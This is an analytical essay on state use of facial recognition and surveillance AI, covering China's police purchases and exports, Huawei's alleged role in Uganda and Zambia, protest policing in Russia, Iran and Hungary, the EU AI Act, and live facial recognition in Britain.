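Grid workers may also neglect their duties by skipping patrols or reporting that all is well to avoid a risky confrontation. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes how Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, used 51,611 government contracts to study this problem. Cities now track the workers' phones and require live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that introduced such systems. Zhang argues that watching the state's own workers is cheaper and more acceptable to the public than watching the whole population.

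His finding suggests that part of the effect *AI-tocracy* attributes to facial recognition could come from staff actually carrying out their patrols. Beraja and colleagues counted contracts with "smart city" and urban management offices as police AI, and some of those contracts may have paid for systems that track staff.

The effect may also fade. Chen and Zhan found that the effect of surveillance on everyday rule-following did, using two pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. Protesters may behave differently, but if the effect on them also fades, results from the first years after a purchase would overstate the long-term benefit to the government.

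National protest totals cannot show whether police use of facial recognition reduces unrest. The China Dissent Monitor recorded 48% more protests in the first 11 months of 2025 than a year earlier, according to an analysis for Sky News cited by Tibetan Review. The total for 2025 was over 5,000, an average of more than 1,250 a quarter. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 from April to June 2026. Of these, 305 involved homeowners, a record 36%, which Freedom House links to the crisis in China's property market.

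The rise in 2025 shows that extensive surveillance does not stop people from protesting over money they have lost, but there might have been even more protests without it. The lower figure for 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the project depends on finding posts before censors delete them.

### From police contracts to better software

The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a loop in which repression and innovation support each other. To study how repression supports innovation, Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first government contract from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated but acknowledge that they are inferring the motive.

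Within two years, such a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. The standard error is 3.7, so the true number is probably between 3 and 18. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops, though this share is approximate because the program that sorted software by customer had a median accuracy of 72%.

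Money and data are two possible reasons for the increase. A company that works for the police may gain access to huge numbers of faces and can use what it learns from them in other products. The contracts did not seem to hold back the winners' competitors, who produced at least as much software as before.

To test whether these companies were simply better at winning contracts in tense places, the researchers compared them with companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in similarly tense prefectures. The police contractors still produced almost 10 more products. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the difference to 4, with a standard error of 3.8, so it could be chance. The difference remained clear when the researchers used the weather to identify tense places. They also point out that the adjustment removes part of the real benefit, since police work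 helps companies partly through larger contracts.

The contractors also became about three times as likely to start exporting, according to Beraja and colleagues. Their chance of doing so rose 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more than that of companies with other government contracts. But only about 1% of companies with a politically motivated contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so the estimate depends on very few exporters, and its lower limit is close to zero.

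The study doesn't show a complete loop, because nobody measured whether the new software made later police systems better at preventing unrest, and more products are not necessarily better ones. If, as the study found, police buy after unrest and their purchases reduce it, they will have less reason to buy again. The loop keeps growing only if police go on buying in quiet times, or if commercial and foreign customers pay for further development.

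In a footnote, Beraja and colleagues say they do not think that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, at least not yet, or that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation. These limits are easy to miss because the article's summary says that AI innovation "entrenches the regime". The results concern unrest in individual prefectures, not the government's survival.

### Many buyers, one set of goals

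The police chief in the invented example bought cameras because of a ministry ranking, a low price and a neighbouring city. Beraja and colleagues' results suggest that unrest also influences such purchases. Hundreds of prefectures make their own purchases, and on average they buy more after unrest, without a separate order from Beijing each time. One would expect this pattern if purchases depend more on the local official's job than on who holds it.

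But an average can hide large differences, and the study did not compare how successive leaders of the same city reacted to similar protests. Its check on promotion prospects looked at unrest, not purchases, so it cannot show whether ambitious leaders buy more facial recognition technology. A fuller test of whether replacing a leader makes a difference would follow cities as their leaders changed.

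Officials have good reason to react alike. Under a rule known as the "one-vote veto", a serious failure to keep order can block a local leader's promotion, however well they have done in other areas. Grid workers, at the lowest level, face similar pressure. In many of the neighbourhoods that Guo studied, they start each month with 10 points, and losing points can reduce their pay. They lose one point for failing to visit people on a watch list, but two to five if a complaint grows into collective action. Facial recognition appeals to a city leader under this kind of pressure even if it prevents few protests, because buying it shows superiors that the leader has responded.

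These incentives came from the central government, not from AI. It made stability a condition of promotion long before facial recognition was available, and it created national surveillance programmes, such as Skynet, that local police buy equipment for. Replacing one mayor would probably change little, but Beijing could alter every mayor's behaviour by changing what it rewards. For example, if officials lost as many points for unpaid wages as for the protests that follow, more of them might act against the employer before looking for the organisers.

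## Who sells surveillance AI abroad, and who asks for it?

Beijing sets the incentives for China's mayors, but not for the foreign governments that buy Chinese surveillance systems. Those governments may want the systems for their own reasons, or they may buy because a company arrives with a finished plan and a cheap loan. The result of the replacement test depends on which is true, because a different decision in Beijing would prevent much of the harm only if Chinese companies and banks create most of the demand.

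The evidence mostly suggests that buyers' demand drives sales of surveillance AI abroad. Companies from 36 countries have made such sales, and China accounts for fewer than one in six of the deals that researchers have found. But Chinese sales lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, while American sales do not. Chinese loans probably also matter a great deal to governments that could not otherwise pay.

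### The Carnegie index

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) was one of the first attempts to count the users of this technology. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published Feldstein's index. With one full-time researcher and some volunteers, he searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries. He looked for facial recognition, "smart policing" software that analyses police data, and safe city systems, which are packages of cameras, networks and analysis software that companies sell to city or national governments.

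At least 75 countries were using some form of AI surveillance technology. Facial recognition was the most common, in 64 countries, followed by safe city systems in 56 and smart policing in 52.

Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, and the telecommunications company Huawei supplied at least 50 of them. American companies, led by IBM, Palantir and Cisco, were present in 32. Many governments bought from companies in several countries at once. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was helping to build safe cities, the Japanese company NEC was selling facial recognition cameras, and the British arms manufacturer BAE had sold mass surveillance systems.

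Democracies were keen buyers too. Feldstein found the technology in 51% of advanced democracies, 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the regimes in between. The French port of Marseille hired the Chinese company ZTE in 2016 to help build a surveillance network with nearly a thousand cameras, and Huawei gave the northern town of Valenciennes a system as a showcase. Feldstein concluded that regime type did not predict well which countries would adopt surveillance AI. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had the technology. Wealth probably explains part of both patterns.

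These figures count against only the simplest form of the early prediction that autocracies would adopt the technology more than other governments. The index records whether a country has surveillance AI, not how much, so one city's system counts the same as a national network. Feldstein also did not try to separate lawful from unlawful use or to link any system to harm. He thought autocratic and semi-autocratic governments were more likely to abuse the technology, but he based that judgement on their record and institutions, not on the index.

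*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance publication IPVM, found a more basic problem: some of Carnegie's sources described ordinary cameras without AI, including installations in China and South Korea from 2009. It also found that the ranking of companies reflected which of them advertised their projects. Huawei publicised its safe cities, while its Chinese rival Hikvision was selling AI cameras in almost every country. Americans could order online the same facial recognition model that Hikvision supplied in Xinjiang.

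Feldstein removed the faulty examples IPVM pointed out. He replied that he wanted to record government use at scale, such as a thousand cameras linked to a control room, rather than a few cameras bought by a police department. The aim is sensible, but a yes-or-no index is a poor way to show scale.

### Who sells to whom

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who studied police contracts in China, used Feldstein's sources to build a larger dataset for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They checked his 1,300 references and confirmed that 313 described an international sale of surveillance AI. They then searched for more sales by the same companies and by 2,878 others from a financial database. In total, they found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries.

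China was the largest exporter with 250 deals (15%), just ahead of the United States with 215 (13%). China also led in smart city systems with 158 deals, followed by Germany with 124. The table shows the average number of import deals per country among the 100 largest economies. The figures for "other countries" are the total minus China and the United States.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
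|---|---:|---:|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals to buy surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies did. They tend to be richer, and a few of them bought far more than the rest. Chinese sellers were involved in about a quarter of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 9% of those with mature democracies. Even so, roughly two-thirds of the deals with the less democratic buyers involved a seller from neither China nor the United States. Keeping surveillance AI away from these governments would mean addressing sales from Europe, Israel and Japan as well.

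### Is surveillance AI different from other exports?

China exports a lot of almost everything, so its many surveillance deals could reflect its size as a trading power. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 product categories linked to other advanced technologies, such as robotics, drones and genomics. For each pair of countries, they checked whether any trade took place, adjusting for the size of both economies and the distance between them.

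China's advantage over the average exporter was 47 percentage points greater in surveillance AI than in the other technologies. The average exporter is a weak comparison, because many countries sell no surveillance AI. China's advantage over the United States alone was also greater in surveillance AI, by 17 points.

The same approach can show whether a country's exports favour particular regimes. Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than comparable mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. The standard error is about 10, so the true figure is probably between 2 and 42 points. For the other technologies, the difference was less than half a point. American exports showed no such pattern (−1.5 points, with a range from −17 to 14). When the researchers compared the two exporters directly, the difference was 32 points, with a range from 12 to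 53.

Chinese exports seem to lean towards less democratic buyers, but how strongly is very uncertain. When Beraja and colleagues allowed for buyers' legal systems and religions, the estimate stayed at 22 points, but its uncertainty range just included zero.

American companies' restrictions on sales don't explain the contrast with China, which predates them. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on sales to certain governments or police forces, the first of them in 2018. Chinese exports already leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies in deals up to 2017, although less strongly and less certainly. American exports in that period leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points, a pattern that disappears when later deals are included.

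Beraja and colleagues also report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI relative to other technologies. After allowing for economic size and distance, these countries were about as likely as mature democracies to trade with a given exporter in surveillance AI, but almost 4 percentage points less likely to do so in other technologies, such as robotics and genomics. This gives some support to the early prediction about adoption, but it does not show that autocracies buy more surveillance AI than mature democracies or are the main customers.

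Because the data come largely from company announcements and news reports, they also miss secret sales, and American companies may be more embarrassed than Chinese ones to announce a contract with a dictator. The researchers checked for this by comparing China with the rest of the world excluding the United States, and found much the same results. They included sales between companies because a local company often buys equipment on a government's behalf, but some of those sales may have nothing to do with the state. The results were similar for smart city systems alone, where the customer is usually a government.

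The number of deals is also a poor measure of how much technology was sold. Huawei's safe city service in Laos counts as one deal, and so does the security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The value is known for only about 5% of deals. The data end in 2021, so they don't cover the spread of language models in policing or any later change in who sells.

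### Purchases in years of unrest

Chinese police buy more facial recognition after local unrest, and Beraja and colleagues looked for the same pattern abroad. In autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal was 7 percentage points higher in a year with one standard deviation more unrest. The estimate rose to 9 points when they allowed for each country's long-term trend. Both estimates are imprecise. The first has a range of about zero to 15 points, and the second about zero to 19. The chance of a deal was not clearly higher two years before the unrest or in the two years after it.

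They found no such pattern in mature democracies, in other advanced technologies from China, or in surveillance AI from the United States, but arms imports from China did rise in the same way. Governments under pressure seem to have bought surveillance AI and weapons together.

The researchers take the sudden jump as a sign that unrest caused the purchases, but this evidence is weaker than their weather-based evidence from inside China. A government that decides on a crackdown may provoke protests and order cameras in the same year, and annual data cannot show which came first. The measure of unrest is also very broad, covering about 18 million events in the news worldwide, including expressions of disapproval, investigations and sanctions as well as protests and riots.

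### Do the imports damage elections?

Beraja and colleagues found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had a greater decline in election quality between the mid-2000s and the end of the 2010s. They measured election quality with an index based on questions such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether the vote was peaceful. Imports one standard deviation higher were associated with a fall of about 0.56 on the index, which is large given that the index's standard deviation among such countries is 0.6.

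The researchers say only that the imports "coincide with" this decline, and suggest that both may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter control. For example, a president who decides to stay in office beyond a term limit might bar his strongest rival from the ballot, close two newspapers and order cameras for the capital. The next election would be less fair, but it would have been just as unfair without the cameras. The country would still appear in the comparison as one that bought surveillance AI and then became less democratic.

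Two of the study's other findings fit this explanation. Elections also got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest. That estimate, 0.67, was slightly larger than the one for China, but so imprecise that its range just includes zero. If elections get worse whichever country sells the equipment, the buying government's own plans are a more likely cause than anything special about Chinese technology. Arms imports also rose, which suggests that the cameras were part of a wider effort to hold on to power.

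In mature democracies, the researchers found no consistent decline after purchases from China. This could mean that courts and a free press prevent abuse, or that these governments were not trying to weaken elections.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* comes closer to measuring cause and effect, though for a different technology. It covers transfers from Huawei, much of whose business is phone and internet networks. It uses a method called generalized synthetic control to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without the transfers, based on countries that had followed a similar path. In autocracies, the transfers increased digital repression, which includes online surveillance, internet shutdowns and punishing people for what they post. The study found no effect in democracies. If that is right, imports can make repression easier without making governments want to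 repress. But the result does not show that facial recognition cameras have the same effect.

### Huawei in Uganda and Zambia

In the best-known allegations against a seller, The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped security officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents.

In Uganda, the target was Bobi Wine, a pop star turned member of parliament who was preparing to run against President Yoweri Museveni. According to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*, Huawei technicians reportedly helped the authorities use spyware to monitor him. This allowed officials to disrupt concerts they feared would turn into political rallies. In Zambia, the targets were bloggers who ran a news site critical of President Edgar Lungu. Huawei staff reportedly helped intercept messages and used phone data to track people's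 locations.

Everyone accused denied the allegations. Museveni's spokesman called the claim about Huawei "totally false", and Zambia's government spokeswoman called the article malicious. Huawei said its code of conduct forbids anything that compromises its clients' data or privacy. That assurance does little for Wine, since the client was the government and not the person under surveillance. China's embassy in Uganda also dismissed the report.

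If the newspaper's account is correct, Huawei employees supplied the skill for spying that the governments wanted. The journalists found no evidence of spying by or for Beijing in Africa. African Arguments' *Insiders Insight* (2019) describes the Ugandan and Zambian incidents as unconnected, which also makes a single plan run from China less likely. The employees would still share the blame, because they would have known whom they were helping to monitor.

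Huawei was more active in Uganda's next purchase. According to Feldstein's summary of the investigation, Huawei employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algeria and study a video surveillance system in Algiers. The officials went in 2017, and one told the newspaper that they had discussed "hacking individuals in the opposition who can threaten national security". A Chinese embassy official also accompanied Ugandans to Huawei's headquarters, where they learned about systems the company had built elsewhere. Uganda later agreed to buy a facial recognition system from Huawei for US$126 million. Huawei denied that it operated a surveillance system in Algeria.

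In Uganda, supply is hard to separate from demand. The security service already had enemies it wanted to watch, and Huawei, with help from a Chinese diplomat, showed it a more ambitious way to watch them. The spying relied on spyware, phone records and skilled technicians, and no one has reported that it used AI. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how a supplier treats its customers than of the effects of surveillance AI.

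### The push from China

*Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) separates "push" factors, which come from China and its companies, from "pull" factors in the buying country. Greitens counted only large Chinese platforms that combine data from cameras, police records and other sources and feed it to a command centre. At least 80 countries adopted one between 2008 and 2019.

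Countries that were strategically important to China or had high crime rates were more likely to adopt these platforms. A country's level of democracy made little difference. This appears to conflict with the 22-point lean in the trade data, but Greitens studied a narrower product over a shorter period, and Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the size of each buyer's economy and its distance from China. Such an adjustment can reveal a lean that a simple comparison hides, because richer countries, which are more often democracies, buy more of everything.

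Financing is the clearest way that sellers encourage governments to buy surveillance systems. When Xi Jinping visited the Philippines in 2018, the two governments agreed on a 12,000-camera system that Huawei would help to build. It was to cost 20.3 billion pesos (about 400 million US dollars), of which China's state-owned Export-Import Bank would lend 19.1 billion. Feldstein reports that Mauritius had to hire Chinese companies as a condition of long-term Chinese finance. According to USAGM's *China’s AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*, some poorer countries receive surveillance systems in exchange for natural resources, and Chinese companies train local security staff.

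The Chinese state also deals directly with foreign police. The Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), which Greitens co-wrote, covers the surveillance technology and other methods of political control that China provides. In a June 2026 paper, Greitens and her co-authors counted at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements that China had signed with more than 70 countries since 2006. Such agreements may help companies meet customers, but they do not prove that sales followed.

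Domestic demand can also drive exports of surveillance AI. Economists have long observed a "home-market effect", in which countries tend to export the goods that their own buyers want in large quantities. China's police forces buy a lot of facial recognition, and their contractors became more likely to export. A Chinese police department that wanted to prevent protests could have helped create a product for foreign governments with the same aim, without anyone in Beijing planning it.

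Aid in general does not explain the trade. Beraja and colleagues found that countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and that controlling for aid barely changed the tilt of sales towards autocracies and weak democracies. A loan for a particular camera system could still decide whether a government buys it, because total aid also includes roads, ports and power stations and so could hide the effect of such loans.

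### What the buyers want

Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar said publicly that they wanted these systems to fight crime and attract investment. Huawei tailors its sales pitch to such concerns, emphasising extremism in the Middle East and crime in Latin America. Greitens points out that city or regional officials often make the decision to buy, and they may care more about murder rates than about US-China rivalry. Peterson and Hoffman (2022) describe similar motives in democracies and hybrid regimes, which hope automation will reduce police workloads.

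Public statements are weak evidence of motive, since few governments would announce that they were buying cameras to watch the opposition. A government may also be sincere about fighting crime when it signs the contract and still use the system against its critics later. In 2020, Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence on whether Chinese surveillance platforms outside China reduced crime or increased repression.

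Buyers can also refuse or set conditions. After people in Malta objected to facial recognition in a Huawei project, the project's director said Huawei would not operate the equipment and the data would stay in Malta. An official in Thailand's interior ministry told Feldstein that China had not offered the country any AI and that "Thais have to ask." Of the five African countries studied in the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*, four accepted the safe city package that Chinese companies offered and Malawi rejected it. Such sales pitches often succeed, but Malawi's refusal shows that even a poor country can turn one down.

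A wider study by the same British institute, published in March 2026, found that 11 African governments had spent at least 2 billion US dollars on Chinese systems for watching public spaces, as IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports. Nigeria alone spent more than 470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Nyabiage, in the South China Morning Post, writes that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries and that Chinese banks were increasingly providing the credit. These are large sums for governments with many other needs, and loans must be repaid, which suggests real demand. But a minister who wants an impressive project today may care little about a debt that falls due under a successor.

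Beraja and colleagues found that countries that invest little in AI themselves are also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. This fits an ordinary commercial explanation, in which governments import what their own companies cannot make. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) argues that Chinese strategy and local politics interact, since buyers have their own ambitions but what China promotes shapes what they adopt.

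### Could buyers go elsewhere?

The replacement test for sellers is whether a buyer would have obtained a similar system if Huawei or China's government had refused to provide one. Saudi Arabia very probably would have. It is rich, and companies from several democracies already sell it surveillance or computing equipment. Egypt also had an alternative, since the American company Honeywell supplied a safe city package there.

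Chinese sellers do not seem to attract customers by charging less. Among deals whose value Beraja and colleagues knew, the median was 22.5 million US dollars for Chinese sellers and 21.5 million for others. They could not tell how much equipment each sum paid for, so Chinese systems may still offer more for the money.

Credit is harder to replace than equipment. Feldstein names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not have had access to the technology without Chinese loans. If Beijing had refused to lend, their systems could have been delayed or smaller, even if their leaders wanted them just as much. A refusal would probably not have protected the Ugandan opposition leader Bobi Wine from spyware, which costs far less than a national camera network. The case for blaming the seller is therefore strongest where a poor government with a record of repression received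 a large system on credit, and much weaker where a rich government could choose among suppliers.

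## How has facial recognition been used in other autocracies and in democracies?

A government's laws and officials determine whom its police look for with facial recognition. Police in Russia and Iran have used cameras against peaceful protesters and women without headscarves, who had little legal protection. Hungary's parliament let police use the technology on protesters in 2025, but a European court ruling and a change of government soon weakened that power. British police mostly use the technology to find people wanted for crimes. US immigration agents have used photographs collected for border checks to identify people on city streets.

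These cases also help to test the claim that AI policing gradually moves democracies towards authoritarian rule, even if nobody plans it.

### A cardboard protester in the Moscow metro

Moscow had more than 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition by September 2017, and put such cameras in the metro in spring 2018. By September 2020, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had facial recognition software. A federal decree on transport security required the most sensitive metro stations to have video systems that could identify "target persons", and gave the police access to the data.

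The best-documented use of facial recognition against a protester is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram. Within two days it had Glukhin's name and address, although nothing in the pictures identified him. Officers arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest. Glukhin said they told him that the cameras there had recognised him.

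Russian law allows people to protest alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros).

The police may have used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then to find him in the metro. No document proves either use. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the software, and the Russian government did not answer the Court's question about it. The judges inferred that facial recognition had been used from how quickly the police identified him and from the government's own reliance on the decree about metro cameras.

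In July 2023, judges at the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. They had "strong doubts" about the quality of Russian law, which let the police process biometric data for any offence, however minor, and they saw no sign of procedures for authorising or supervising this. But they left open whether police may use facial recognition in general. Cocito (2024) explains in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the ruling requires detailed rules and safeguards but doesn't ban the technology.

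The Court awarded Glukhin 9,800 euros and his legal costs. By then, Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights, and a June 2022 law barred Russian authorities from carrying out the Court's newer judgments.

Other protesters had similar experiences. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project that the Court quotes, counted 219 cases in 2018 in which police detained people after a protest ended, usually one or two people per protest. It found that the practice became widespread from 2020. Officers took people from workplaces, university classes and, in one case, a school lesson. Case files rarely mention facial recognition, so OVD-Info inferred its use from the number of little-known people the police identified and from officers' remarks. It also noted that the police did not use the technology on a large scale against jaywalkers or fare dodgers, which suggests they were mainly interested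 in political opponents.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and reported in March 2023 that facial recognition cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters in Russia. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police had also used the cameras for preventive repression, stopping known activists in the metro before protests began. It is harder to tell whether the cameras reduced protest, because Russia also introduced long prison sentences for criticising the war.

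### Iran's cameras and the headscarf

Iranian officials turned to cameras to enforce an existing part of the penal code, which punished women who appeared in public without a headscarf. In an interview reported in September 2022, the head of the state body that promotes Islamic morals said the government planned to use facial recognition on public transport to identify such women. That month, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, and months of protests followed. In April 2023, the police announced they would use cameras in streets and other public places to identify unveiled women and send them warnings.

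By mid-June, the police had sent almost a million text messages about unveiled women in cars, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts, according to police figures that Amnesty International published that July. The police confiscated only about one car for every 500 messages they sent. Cameras let them detect and warn women with little effort, but punishing women still required officers, car pounds and courts.

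Much of this enforcement did not need facial recognition, because a camera that reads number plates is enough to send a message to a car's owner, even if someone else was driving. In March 2025, United Nations investigators described a wider range of methods, including drones, facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, and an app called Nazer that let police and approved members of the public report a car by its number plate.

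Many women still did not comply, and by 2025 uncovered hair was common in Tehran and other cities. There are no reliable counts from before and after the cameras were introduced, so it is unclear how much the cameras changed behaviour. Some women may have covered their hair only while driving, when detection was most likely.

Iran's parliament approved a much harsher dress law in September 2023. The country's top security council halted it in December 2024, just before it was due to take effect, apparently for fear of new protests. Women had no court that could overrule the police, but enough of them disobeyed to make full enforcement politically dangerous. The cameras deterred women less once it was clear that most of those who disobeyed kept their cars, which is consistent with Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about deterrence.

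### Hungary's law on banned marches

In Hungary, parliament openly voted for each extension of facial recognition. In their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), three Hungarian human rights groups (Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee) describe three steps:

- **2015:** A law allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations.
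- **2024:** Police could also use it for petty offences, but only to identify the alleged offender and only if the offence carried a prison sentence.
- **2025:** Parliament extended it to all petty offences, including those punishable only by a fine.

In February 2025, Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán warned the organisers of Budapest Pride "not to bother preparing for this year's parade". On 18 March, his parliamentary majority passed a law against assemblies that "promote" homosexuality, together with a new rule on facial recognition. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to about 500 euros, which the state could collect like a tax. Anyone who covered their face at a protest already risked up to a year in prison.

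Hungarian police can send a picture from a street camera, their own recordings or any other source to a system run by the Ministry of Energy. The software returns the five closest matches in a national register, and the police may choose a suspect from among them. At least four of the five must be the wrong person, and all five are wrong if the person in the picture is not in the register. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked how accurate the software was, but the authorities refused to say. The police replied that they kept no statistics on wrongful identifications.

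Liberties' *Democracy & Justice* argues that the measure served mainly as a deterrent, since the police could not realistically identify everyone at a large demonstration. If so, it failed in Budapest. *Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre* (Vatai, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site HVG, reports that an estimated 300,000 or more people joined the march in June 2025, up from 35,000 the year before. A Pride spokeswoman told Vatai that opposition to the government had motivated much of the crowd. Without the threat of facial recognition, the crowd might have been even larger, or it might have been smaller because fewer people would have been angry.

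The city had declared the march a municipal event, and the police announced that they would not fine participants. But in Pécs, a smaller city, police questioned the organiser of a banned Pride march as a criminal suspect and recommended that prosecutors charge him.

Orbán lost power in April 2026. In May, Budapest's police chief, Tamás Terdik, who had held the post under Orbán, told the city assembly that the police had found no reason to ban that year's Pride. With the same police chief and the same national law on assemblies, a new government was enough to produce a different decision, which makes this unusually close to a test of replacing the government alone.

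It is not a perfect test, because the police had a legal reason to change course as well as a political one. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) explains that the European Union's highest court had ruled that April against the child protection provision on which the ban depended.

The wider facial recognition rule was still in force in June 2026, when human rights groups asked the new government to repeal it. The next month, the health minister switched off the facial recognition that hospitals had used to check staff in and out, according to Népszava's *Itt a vége, kikapcsolták az arcfelismerő rendszereket a magyarországi kórházakban* (2026). In October, parliament removed the restrictions on depicting homosexuality from the child protection law, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ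 ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). Human rights advocates welcomed the vote but called for a review of other discriminatory laws from the Orbán years.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, except when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
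- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find someone suspected of one of the serious crimes on a list that includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law to allow any of these uses. A court or independent authority must then approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if they are refused.

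The Act also bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Nor may companies and governments build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. But none of the Act's rules cover systems used exclusively for national security, and a government that wants to watch its critics may call them a security threat.

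Attending a banned march in Hungary fits none of the three exceptions, so the ban applies if the Hungarian police identify people in "real time". The three Hungarian groups argue that officers could open a case during a march and send in pictures immediately, which would make the system almost instantaneous. The Act's definition of "real time" includes short delays, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting briefly. On this basis, four civil liberties organisations argued in ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) that the 2025 law was illegal.

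The ban does not apply if the police wait several days and then search their recordings. The Act's separate rules for such searches are looser and not yet in force. They will require a court or other authority to approve many searches, but not the first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. This leaves a large gap in protection for protesters, because police can punish someone just as effectively a week later. Glukhin's identification from pictures on Telegram would have fallen under these looser rules.

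### Live facial recognition in Britain

Police in England and Wales usually put live facial recognition cameras on vans in busy streets. The software compares everyone who passes with a watchlist, and officers check each alert before stopping anyone. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new* (2025) reports that this led to 962 arrests in London between September 2024 and September 2025. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts.

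Results differ widely between police forces. The figures below come from the police, except those for the railway stations, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch published.

| Force | Faces scanned | Correct alerts or arrests | False alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 arrests | 10 |
| Sussex Police, first deployments | 180,000 | 61 alerts | 0 |
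| Greater Manchester Police, 29 December 2025 | 34,400 | 11 alerts | 0 |
| British Transport Police, London stations pilot | over 330,000 | 0 alerts | 1 |

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records a watchlist of 8,684 people for the Manchester deployment. Comparing every face with every entry would have meant almost 300 million comparisons in under four and a half hours. The deployment produced 11 alerts and three arrests. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports one false alert and no matches at the railway stations. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police describe their system as 100% accurate, but that figure covers only the alerts, and nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without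 triggering one.

The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system gave about one false alert per 300,000 faces. That is far below the rate of one in 100 in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, because London's police look for particular faces instead of predicting threats, and accept only close matches. If each arrest followed from one correct alert, at most about 1% of their alerts were false.

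Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people about 5% of the time by chance. If the share was 13.5%, as in London's population at the 2021 census, this would almost never happen by chance.

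The police also stress that no false alert led to an arrest. But in 2024 a false match near London Bridge led officers to stop Shaun Thompson, a black man who volunteers with young people at risk of violence, and ask for his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court.

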